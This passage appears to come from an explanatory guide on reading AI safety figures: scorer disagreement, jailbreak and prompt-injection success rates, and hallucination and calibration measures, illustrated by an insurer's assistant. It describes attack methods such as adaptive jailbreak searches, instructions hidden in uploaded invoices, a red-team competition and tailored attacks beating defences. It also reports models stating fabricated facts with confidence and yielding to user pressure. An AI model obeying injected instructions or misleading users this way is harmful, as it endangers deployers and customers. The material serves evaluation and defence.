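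Here is how the five scorers rated the same responses to one benchmark's prompts, those of ForbiddenQuestions:

| Scorer | What it looks for | Responses rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer to the question | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | An answer that is specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A high degree of compliance that violates policy | about 29% |
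| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

A developer could truthfully report any of these figures, but a deployer who saw only the percentage would not know which standard it was based on.

Across the whole experiment, the choice of scorer seemed to matter more than the choice of prompts. The unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when Khan and Hadfield-Menell swapped scorers and kept the prompts fixed, compared with 9.9 points when they swapped prompts and kept the scorer fixed. But scorers caused more variation for only 8 of the 13 models, and they call the comparison "suggestive rather than conclusive". Their design also can't separate the effect of the grading model from that of its instructions. Most of the models they tested were small, and some of the graders were old, so the spread might be smaller with current ones.

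Simple programs make grading errors too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) describes a program that looked for a capital letter to find the model's choice in a multiple-choice test. When a response began "I can determine that...", the program took "I" as the answer. Gringras found the bug only by reading the raw responses. Fixing it shrank the gap between two software frameworks running the tests from 48 points to 15.

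Measured safety also differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points on most of the benchmarks when Gringras gave models the same items as multiple-choice and as open-ended questions. A program scored one format and a language model scored the other, so the gap reflects the combination of question format and scoring method. It doesn't show that the models behaved less safely in either format.

### Why comparisons are steadier than scores

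If a grader scores every model ten points too low, its absolute scores are wrong but the differences between models are right. A deployer can therefore use the grader to help choose between two models even without trusting its absolute scores.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, studied the case of a Norwegian public agency that has to choose a model without a safety benchmark in its own language. One model plays the user and probes the candidate model, and another grades the conversation for severity. They varied all three models. The more capable graders often gave different absolute scores, but they largely agreed on which candidate was safer and which failures were critical. The weakest grader was unusable because it rated 44% of severe failures as minor or as passes.

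Gautam and colleagues found that stronger probers drew out more failures and changed the differences between candidates as well as their scores. They therefore treat a result as valid only for the scenarios, prober, grader and settings used to produce it. Their evidence is limited because they used eight scenarios and mainly checked whether the tool could distinguish ordinary models from versions altered to stop refusing, which is a large difference. They did not measure how much of the graders' disagreement cancels out when candidates are compared.

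Smaller differences between models are less dependable. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked their 13 models under the different prompt sets and scorers, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it rated nearly everything unsafe. Gemma-2-IT was always among the three safest, and two models altered to remove refusals were always among the four least safe, but the order of the models in between depended on the test. The three models whose ranks varied most were all fine-tuned for a field, two for finance and one for medicine. One of the finance models moved across nine of the 13 positions. An insurer comparing models fine-tuned for insurance should be wary of a ranking from a single benchmark.

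The benchmarks' agreement also depended on the type of harm. In an exploratory analysis, they ranked models similarly on fraud (average correlation 0.84) but not on privacy (0.29).

Gringras asked whether averaging several safety benchmarks would give a more reliable comparison, using six models, four benchmarks and four ways of running each model. The generalisability coefficient is close to 1 if models would keep their relative positions on other benchmarks and set-ups, and close to 0 if they would not. It was estimated at 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88. Only five models had complete data for this calculation, so it can't establish whether the average is nearly worthless or very good. The largest share of the variation, 58.8%, came from particular models doing well on particular benchmarks. On the test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the best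 model depended on the question format, with GPT-5.2 scoring highest on multiple-choice questions and Claude Opus 4.6 on open-ended ones.

The mix of inputs can reverse a comparison between two models, even with a perfect grader. Suppose the model in the earlier example fails on 0.1% of simple requests and 4.1% of complex ones, while a rival fails on 0.6% and 2%. The rival fails more often overall when 90% of requests are simple (0.7% versus 0.5%), but less often when 30% are simple (1.6% versus 2.9%). Chance can also make one model appear better. In NIST's analysis, some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of similar questions.

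### Four kinds of claim

Developers make four kinds of claim about failures, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Example | What the developer needs to report | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | "The model has invented a policy term" | The input, the response and the model version | How often it happens |
| It occurs at a rate under stated conditions | "It invents a term in 3% of answers to these questions" | Number and kinds of inputs, configuration, grader and interval | The rate on other inputs |
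| One model fails less than another | "Version 2 invents fewer terms than version 1" | The same inputs, settings and grader for both, and an interval for the difference | That either is good enough |
| A search of stated effort found nothing | "We looked for invented terms in 1,000 answers and found none" | How the developer searched, how much, and what the grader could miss | That the failure never happens |

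A single verified example proves that a failure exists, however small the test. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) stresses that finding a failure does not tell you how probable it is. This matters most when someone has used a program to search for bad inputs. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss common ones by searching the wrong inputs.

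For the same reason, the rule of three doesn't apply to most red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail. Testers choose their attacks and learn from each one, so 1,000 failed attacks are not 1,000 independent draws from what real attackers will try. The developer can still describe the effort. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recorded attack results with the model, the grader, the attacker's assumed access and the number of attempts allowed, where the studies reported these details.

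"We tested extensively and found no invented policy terms" could describe a test of 50 questions or 50,000. The insurer could do much more with a statement like "We drew 1,000 questions at random from insurers' chat logs, all in English, and asked each once; a grader that catches about 90% of invented terms found none." It could then calculate an upper bound of about 0.33% on the rate of invented terms for similar English questions, and it would know that it still has to test Polish.

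## Jailbreak and prompt injection rates

An attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model, because attackers choose the wording most likely to work and try again when it fails. The insurer can check its chat logs to see how often customers ask about exclusions, but it has no such record of attackers.

Three figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much the success rate of prompt injection depends on the attacks used. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded. When the researchers later replayed 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one model, 2.5% succeeded against Opus 4.5. On another benchmark, using attacks that the security firm Gray Swan called "very strong", a single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's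 *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

### How testers produce the number

The cheapest way to measure these rates is to run a fixed set of attacks. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) disguised each of 7,826 harmful requests in six well-known ways, for a total of 46,956 attempts per model. Claude Fable 5 gave a harmful answer to 17 of them (0.04%) and Claude Opus 4.8 to 80 (0.17%). Anyone can repeat such a test on the next model and compare the results. But developers can train their models to resist known attacks, and the attacks in a fixed set do not change when a model refuses.

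Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, also tested an adaptive attack, in which a second language model read each reply and rewrote the request. This search produced harmful answers to 5.02% of the requests for Fable 5 and 8.52% for Opus 4.8. The Fable 5 rate is more than 100 times its rate under the fixed set of attacks. Part of the gap arises because a fixed attack gets one try, while a search that sends many prompts still counts as one attempt.

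Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition in which 464 people devised attacks on 13 models. Gray Swan ran it with a $40,000 prize pool and sponsorship from AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model took a specified harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, looked at the model's responses, and submitted the promising ones for judging. Dziemian and colleagues calculate the success rate from all attempts, so the 8,648 successes give a rate of 3.2%. As a share of submissions, the rate is 12.8%.

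The rates reflect uneven effort, since participants chose which scenarios to attack and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. Still, participants kept succeeding against every model at a roughly steady pace, with no sign that they were running out of weaknesses.

Developers pay people who find a working attack through bug bounties, and they also hire testers directly. They usually report how many hours the testers spent, without a success rate. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that one firm spent roughly 100 hours attacking the cybersecurity safeguards and completed one of the harmful tasks, while another spent around 16 hours and completed none.

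### The figures for Claude Opus 5

The Opus 5 card, which Anthropic published in July 2026, includes prompt injection results from a newer Gray Swan benchmark. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which were chosen because they worked on many models. Without Anthropic's additional safeguards, single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time.

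The other results come from attackers who refined their methods. The table gives figures for Opus 5 with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before acting.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios that fell at least once | Scenarios that fell with safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use (clicking and typing on a screen) | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
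| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

A developer could truthfully describe the coding result as "over 99% of attacks failed" or as "in a third of scenarios, at least one attack succeeded". As with the 100 test invoices, the second figure matters more if attackers can keep trying.

The browsing result with safeguards is the best in the table, but it does not show that attacks never work. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of real scenarios, by the rule of three. The result also applies to Anthropic's own browsing product with its strongest safeguards on, and API customers can't assume they get the same safeguards.

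Small differences in these counts mean little. When Anthropic added safeguards to another model, Claude Mythos 5, in the coding test, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt rose from 8 to 11. These changes are most likely due to chance.

### What happens over many attempts

Deployers often have a rate for one attempt and want to know the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the reasoning behind the rule of three gives

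P(at least one success in *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic measured 3.1% for a single attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark. The formula gives 1 − 0.969^15, or about 38%, for 15 attempts. The measured figure was 20.0%. The formula is too high in every other case too:

| Model and test | Per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
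| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |
| Opus 5, browsing | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 9% |

The computer use row shows why. Anthropic's attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%, which makes at least one success in 200 attempts practically certain. No attempt succeeded in the other 13 scenarios. The formula assumes the successes were spread evenly across all 14, so it predicts at least one success in about nine of them.

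If attempts on scenario *i* succeed at rate *p*ᵢ, the expected share of scenarios that fall within *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*. This expression rises steeply with *p*ᵢ at first and then flattens, because a scenario that has already fallen can't fall again. When rates are uneven, the average is therefore always lower than the result of putting the average rate into the formula. Suppose that for GPT-5.6 Sol, a fifth of the scenarios each had a 15.5% success rate and the rest never fell. The average rate would still be 3.1%, but only 18% of scenarios would fall within 15 attempts, close to the measured 20.0%.

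So the formula gives an upper bound, as long as each scenario's success rate stays the same across attempts. An attacker who learns from failures could succeed more often than that.

This is only partly good news for the insurer, which has just one assistant. A persistent attacker will almost certainly get through if that assistant resembles a vulnerable scenario, but may never succeed if it resembles the others. The 0.54% figure is an average across 14 scenarios and describes neither case, so the insurer should ask what the vulnerable scenarios had in common.

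### Differences between settings and over time

In February 2026, Anthropic reported attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 that varied widely by setting. VentureBeat noted that no attack succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These last two percentages are probably shares of scenarios, since they match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer use test had 14 scenarios.

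The insurer's assistant reads files and calls tools. In the competition, this kind of work was the most vulnerable overall, with 4.82% of attempts succeeding, compared with 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, was more vulnerable in computer use, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded, than in tool use, where 8.9% did. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate when attacks came directly through chat and a higher one when they came through tools and outside content, which is the relevant rate for an insurer worried about invoices.

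Changing one setting can raise or lower the attack success rate, depending on the test. Opus 4.8 was more robust with extended thinking in the coding test (7.03% of attempts succeeded, against 17.44% without it) but less robust with it in the browsing test (31.5% against 17.8%).

Attack success rates from different dates are hard to compare. In coding, the rate was 0% for Opus 4.6 in February and 7.03% for its successor, Opus 4.8, in the July card. The newer model may be weaker, but the attacks may also be stronger, because Gray Swan's attacking software learns from experience with earlier models. Anthropic has also retired an older benchmark because its models had nearly perfect scores on it. A trend is informative only when old and new models take the same test, as in July, when Anthropic measured coding rates of 7.03% for Opus 4.8 and 0.56% for Opus 5.

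OpenAI has published a comparison of this kind for jailbreaks. On its own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but it is little evidence of how well the model resists hidden text in a repair invoice. The result also doesn't carry over to later releases such as GPT-6.2 Astra, just as the Opus 5 figures don't carry over to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

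### Whether the tests are harsher than real attacks

Anthropic calls the conditions of its adaptive tests "deliberately permissive". The attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target product works and risks detection with every try. Dziemian and colleagues make a similar point about the competition, whose participants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. They regard their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks and warn against treating them as real-world frequencies.

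This argument is fairly convincing for the insurer when the attacker is a dishonest garage, which never sees the system prompt and may send only one invoice per repair. It is weaker when the attacker is a dishonest customer, who can upload ten versions of an invoice and read the assistant's reply to each.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that tests can be too easy to pass. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and tailored attacks to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the tailored attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. For one model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96%. For two defences that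 rely on careful prompting, it rose from as low as 1% to over 95%. The four filters tested did little better, although the most resistant held the rate to 71%.

People were better attackers than programs in tests by Nasr and colleagues. Automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected group of scenarios, while the participants in a human competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues show that a low score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of security. Their results do not mean that Opus 5 would fall to 90% of attacks. Many of the defences they tested were research prototypes, and the attackers had large computing budgets and sometimes saw a filter's confidence score. They also wanted to learn whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much work it would take.

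Anthropic cites their paper and gives the same warning about fixed benchmarks, but its own tests differ in how far the attacker adapted to Opus 5:

- In the Gray Swan benchmark the attacks are fixed, and people wrote them against earlier models.
- In coding, the attacking software trained on earlier models before Anthropic pointed it at Opus 5.
- In computer use, the software trained directly on the test cases.
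- A live bug bounty, in which people would attack Opus 5 itself, was still being set up when the card came out.

The first item matters because attacks on weaker models often fail against stronger ones. None of the sampled competition attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A new model may therefore do well on old attacks partly because they weren't developed against it. Anthropic acknowledges the reverse problem for Gemini 3.1 Pro, saying its result is not comparable because participants had attacked that model when the benchmark's attacks were collected.

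Anthropic's tests give attackers a lot of knowledge and many attempts, but less opportunity to adapt to the new model. In real use, strangers who get one try will plausibly succeed less often than the attackers in the tests. There is much less support for expecting the same of skilled people who can study a product for weeks.

### Fable 5 and the meaning of "jailbreak"

Outside researchers' results for Claude Fable 5 look quite different from Anthropic's. Franco's automated attacks got 620 harmful answers out of the model. Anthropic states in the Opus 5 card that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for either Opus 5 or Fable 5. In its earlier launch-time assessment, it concluded that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards was ["extremely difficult (though not impossible)"].

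Both can be true because Anthropic and Franco use different measures. Anthropic grades a jailbreak by how much it adds to the attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A critical jailbreak is severe on all four. Franco counted an attack as successful if at least four of five judging models rated the answer harmful, in categories ranging from malware to insults and copyright. Franco's adaptive search succeeded on only 0.6% of cybersecurity requests to Fable 5, which fits Anthropic's account.

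The results on child safety are harder to reconcile. Fable 5 gave no harmful answers in Anthropic's test of direct, single-message requests, but Franco's adaptive search succeeded on 10.2% of child safety requests. A deployer who saw only the first result would have had no warning of the second. Anthropic's tests of longer conversations gave some warning, because without a system prompt Fable 5 behaved appropriately throughout in only 88% of conversations.

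The two testers rank the models differently. Fable 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's plain harmful requests, giving harmful answers to 3.1% of them against 2.5%. It did much better in the attacks Franco ran on all the models, which succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5 and 5.76% against Opus 4.8. Much of Fable 5's advantage under adaptive search came from declining to answer. It replied to 56.1% of the attempts, and Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0%. When Franco counted only the attempts that got a reply, the search succeeded about equally often, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

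Franco also tested Fable 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September described as its most capable model. It was the least robust of the three at Franco's chosen standard. How many judges had to agree made a large difference:

| Judges who had to rate an answer harmful | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
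| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 performed best at every threshold, but the order of the other two depended on the rule. Franco used a different attacking model for the later round, so the size of the rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is uncertain, and Franco defends only its direction.

A public argument in June 2026 was about the same question of definition. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced Fable 5 on 9 June and said that Opus 4.8 would answer queries on some sensitive topics instead. Heal Security reported Anthropic's claim that more than 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Within days, a well-known attacker of AI models who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced that they had bypassed the safeguards by using several AI agents together.

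Anthropic disputed this. SecurityWeek reported that the company examined the researcher's examples and said that some outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already public. Anthropic added that a wider review of recent usage had found no sign that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards.

The two sides disagreed partly about facts and partly about what should count:

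- **Which model answered.** Because Fable 5 passes some queries to Opus 4.8, an answer alone doesn't show which model wrote it. Anthropic has good reason to care about the difference when it assesses Fable 5. A deployer has less reason, since its user sees the answer either way.
- **Whether the content was dangerous.** If a jailbreak means getting a model to answer what it should refuse, public information can count. If it means giving an attacker new abilities, public information does not.
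- **How widely the method worked.** The bug bounty claim concerned universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests. A bypass that works on a few would not contradict it.

The examples could show at most that a bypass existed, not how often it worked. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's review, and a review of usage can miss attacks that nobody recognises as attacks.

Neither definition covers the insurer's own rule against promising payment. A violation of that rule would score near the bottom of Anthropic's severity scale, but the insurer might have to pay for the burst pipe.

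### What a developer can say about an attack that still works

If a developer publishes a hidden instruction that makes its model misuse tools while a fix is still weeks away, criminals can use the attack at once, possibly against other developers' models too. In the competition, the 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models.

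If the developer says nothing, deployers will keep running tools that they might otherwise have restricted. Nasr and colleagues published their attack methods for a related reason, arguing that without capable public tests, people would go on deploying defences that only appear to work.

Dziemian and colleagues released only some of their attack data to the public and shared more with selected groups. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave the full data to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. They published the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. They also offer to run the full benchmark on request, so others can learn how a model scores without receiving the attacks.

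A deployer often doesn't need to see the attack itself. The insurer doesn't need the exact wording of a hidden instruction to decide that a person must approve any claim the assistant opens after reading an uploaded file. It needs to know which channel the attack uses, which model versions it affects, what the model does when the attack succeeds, how often it succeeds, and what reduces the risk. A developer can describe a weakness in general terms, as Anthropic's Opus 5 card does when it reports that failures on harmful requests were concentrated in those presented as fiction, role-play or a mock-up, without supplying prompts that work.

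Publishing a rate helps attackers little, since they can usually find weak points quickly on their own. About half of the successes in Franco's adaptive search of Fable 5 came at the search's first step. Describing a weakness requires more care, because some attacks are obvious once someone knows where to look. For those, the developer can tell affected deployers privately, or publish the protective step and withhold the reason until the fix is ready.

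A developer that knows of a working attack can't truthfully say it knows of no jailbreaks, but it can say it knows of none above a stated severity, provided it explains the scale. It could tell the insurer something like this, which would let the insurer turn on human approval for tool calls the same day: "Instructions hidden in uploaded PDFs made version 2 call a tool in 4% of attempts, and at least once within 50 attempts in 9 of 30 scenarios. Requiring human approval for tool calls prevents the action. We expect a fix in March and will not publish the attacks before then."

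## Hallucination, confidence and calibration

A model can invent a policy term even without an attacker. The insurer wants to know how often this will happen and whether it can use the model's confidence to detect these errors.

Suppose a model gets 1,000 insurance questions and may decline to answer. It answers 600 correctly and 100 wrongly, and declines the other 300. Its accuracy is 60% and its abstention rate is 30%. The 100 wrong answers are:

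- 10% of all the questions
- 14% of the answers it gave (100 of 700)
- 25% of the questions it did not get right (100 of 400).

A developer could truthfully call any of these the hallucination rate. None of them measures calibration, which requires a confidence for every answer.

### AA-Omniscience and its denominator

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark of that name for the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It began with 6,000 short factual questions in six fields, including law, health and business. The test is closed-book, meaning that the model gets no documents or tools. The prompt asks for just the answer and tells the model that it is better to admit not knowing than to be wrong. A second model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Then

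hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

So the rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model failed to get right, including those where it abstained or gave a partial answer.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. This doesn't mean that 59% of Astra's answers are wrong. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly than Astra.

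Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives enough figures to work out how many wrong answers three other models gave. One is a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, so its accuracy *x* satisfies *x* − 0.5(100 − *x*) = 48, which gives about 65%.

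| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% | about 65 | about 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% | 58 | about 5 | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 4% | 48 | about 2 | 46 |

Compared with Carbon, Opus 5.5 gives about 7 more right answers per 100 questions and about 13 more wrong ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

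A more accurate model can have a worse rate even when it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose model A gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and 100 wrong, and abstains on 400. Its rate is 100/500, or 20%. Model B gets 800 right and 80 wrong, and abstains on 120. Its rate is 80/200, or 40%. B is better for customers because it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but its rate is twice as high because the denominator includes only the questions a model didn't get right, and B has fewer of those.

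A model can also get a low rate by rarely answering. One that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and its net score of 0 would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. Of the models tested, the one that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

The rate also depends on the question set. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon in September, but a month later its rate on a revised set was 4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, revised ambiguous or erroneous ones, and added new ones. The new set has 3,000 private questions (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). The revision may have removed questions on which Argon's answers had wrongly counted as hallucinations, but that is a guess.

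### Confident answers from Opus 5

Anthropic ran the public part of AA-Omniscience on Claude Opus 5 and reported 11% higher accuracy and a 6% higher hallucination rate than for Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not specify whether these were percentage points. Opus 5 abstained less often, and its net score improved because the extra right answers outnumbered the extra wrong ones. The public part contains a tenth of the original questions. Anyone can download them, so they could end up in a model's training data.

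Anthropic was also surprised by how often Opus 5 sounded certain of answers in which it had low confidence. In a related analysis, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, and found that when the model made up facts, this activity sometimes represented them as fabrications. The analysis covered conversations that monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, so it can't show how often this happens. But it suggests that a model's internal activity can contain a signal of doubt that doesn't appear in its answer.

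Yet Opus 5 got nearly the top score on a test that Anthropic calls "Overconfidence". In it, a colleague gives the model a faulty command for unfamiliar software and asks for something similar. The model passes if it reads the documentation before running anything risky. A model that passes can still state a doubtful fact with confidence, so the insurer should ask what a test with this name involved.

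Pressure from a user can also change what a model says. For an insurer with angry customers, this matters as much as the model's knowledge. Anthropic tests whether a model will contradict its stated belief under pressure from a user or system prompt. Opus 5 did so slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 5, but less often than most of the other models in the comparison.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

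AA-Omniscience records whether a model answered, not how sure it was. To measure calibration, a tester needs a confidence score for each answer. The score can come from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, from a percentage it states when asked, or from asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. These methods can give different results, so a developer that reports calibration should name the one it used.

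Suppose the insurer collects 20 answers with stated confidences:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 20 points | 2.50 |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0 points | 1.20 |
| 40% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 20 points | 1.00 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

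(10/20 × 0.20) + (5/20 × 0) + (5/20 × 0.20) = 0.15

So the model's confidence is off by 15 percentage points on average.

The Brier score works on individual answers. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, and averages the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome. A right answer at 90% confidence adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Over all 20 answers,

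Brier score = (2.50 + 1.20 + 1.00) / 20 = 0.235

Lower is better for both measures, but they can give different rankings. The model got 11 of the 20 answers right. If it had reported 55% confidence every time, its calibration error would be zero, but its Brier score would be slightly worse, at 0.248. A buyer who looked only at calibration error would prefer the constant 55%, which is useless for deciding which answers a person should check.

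If the insurer replaces the three stated levels with the shares that were actually right (70%, 60% and 20%), the calibration error falls to zero and the Brier score falls to 0.205. The remaining error comes from uncertainty that relabelling can't remove.

Twenty answers are far too few for a real test of calibration. Seven right out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy of about 35% to 93%. Small samples also tend to inflate the calibration error, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy count as error in either direction.

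### Why training can damage confidence

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model is often well calibrated after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Pretraining penalises a model when its probabilities don't match the text. If the model gave its favoured outputs too much probability overall, lowering that probability would reduce the penalty, so training tends to correct the mismatch. Post-training then adjusts the model towards other goals, such as giving answers that people rate highly, and this need not preserve its calibration.

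Two charts in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. This is evidence about one old model, on questions where the only possible answers were A, B, C and D.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that models are also overconfident because fine-tuning often concentrates probability on fewer answers, and because training on human feedback rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. But Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which post-training made models less likely to repeat falsehoods such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

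Hallucination rates have both fallen and risen across recent releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. On the revised questions, the rate then rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures compare finished models, so they don't isolate the effect of post-training, and they measure guessing rather than calibration. Still, the 41-point drop suggests that high rates of guessing are not inevitable.

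Kalai and colleagues blame much of the guessing on how testers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers who optimise models for these scores therefore reward guessing.

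They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer loses one point at a threshold of 50%, the same penalty as in AA-Omniscience's net score, and nine points at a threshold of 90%.

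They show that guessing is the best strategy under the usual scoring. Their argument is theoretical, though, and doesn't establish how much of the guessing in today's models comes from that scoring. Artificial Analysis has since made a small change of the kind they want. In its October index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of a model's overall score and avoiding hallucination for 5%. For a model that gets 60% of questions right and 10% wrong, another guess raises the expected overall score only if it is at least about 65% likely to be right.

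The insurer can choose its own threshold because it has only one application. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical for a general benchmark to set penalties by real-world harm, because harm depends on the application. If a wrong answer about cover costs the insurer nine times as much as a right answer saves, the assistant should answer only when it has more than a 90% chance of being right, and otherwise pass the question to a person.

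### Confidence in a new field

A developer's calibration results on medical or general-knowledge questions may not hold for the insurer's questions. In AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues found that model rankings varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. Grok 4 Fast, a smaller model, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

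These results are a good reason not to choose a model by its overall score. They don't show whether "90% sure" means the same thing in law as in medicine, because a net score combines what a model knows with how readily it guesses. To find out, a tester would have to record the same model's confidence in its answers in both fields and compare the share of right answers at each confidence level.

Even within one field, harder questions can break a confidence threshold. Suppose the insurer sends an answer straight to the customer whenever the model is at least 90% sure. The model is that sure on 90% of the questions it gets right and on 30% of those it gets wrong. Here is what happens with 1,000 easy questions and 1,000 hard ones:

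| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model gets right | 900 | 500 |
| Right answers sent to customers | 810 | 450 |
| Wrong answers sent to customers | 30 | 150 |
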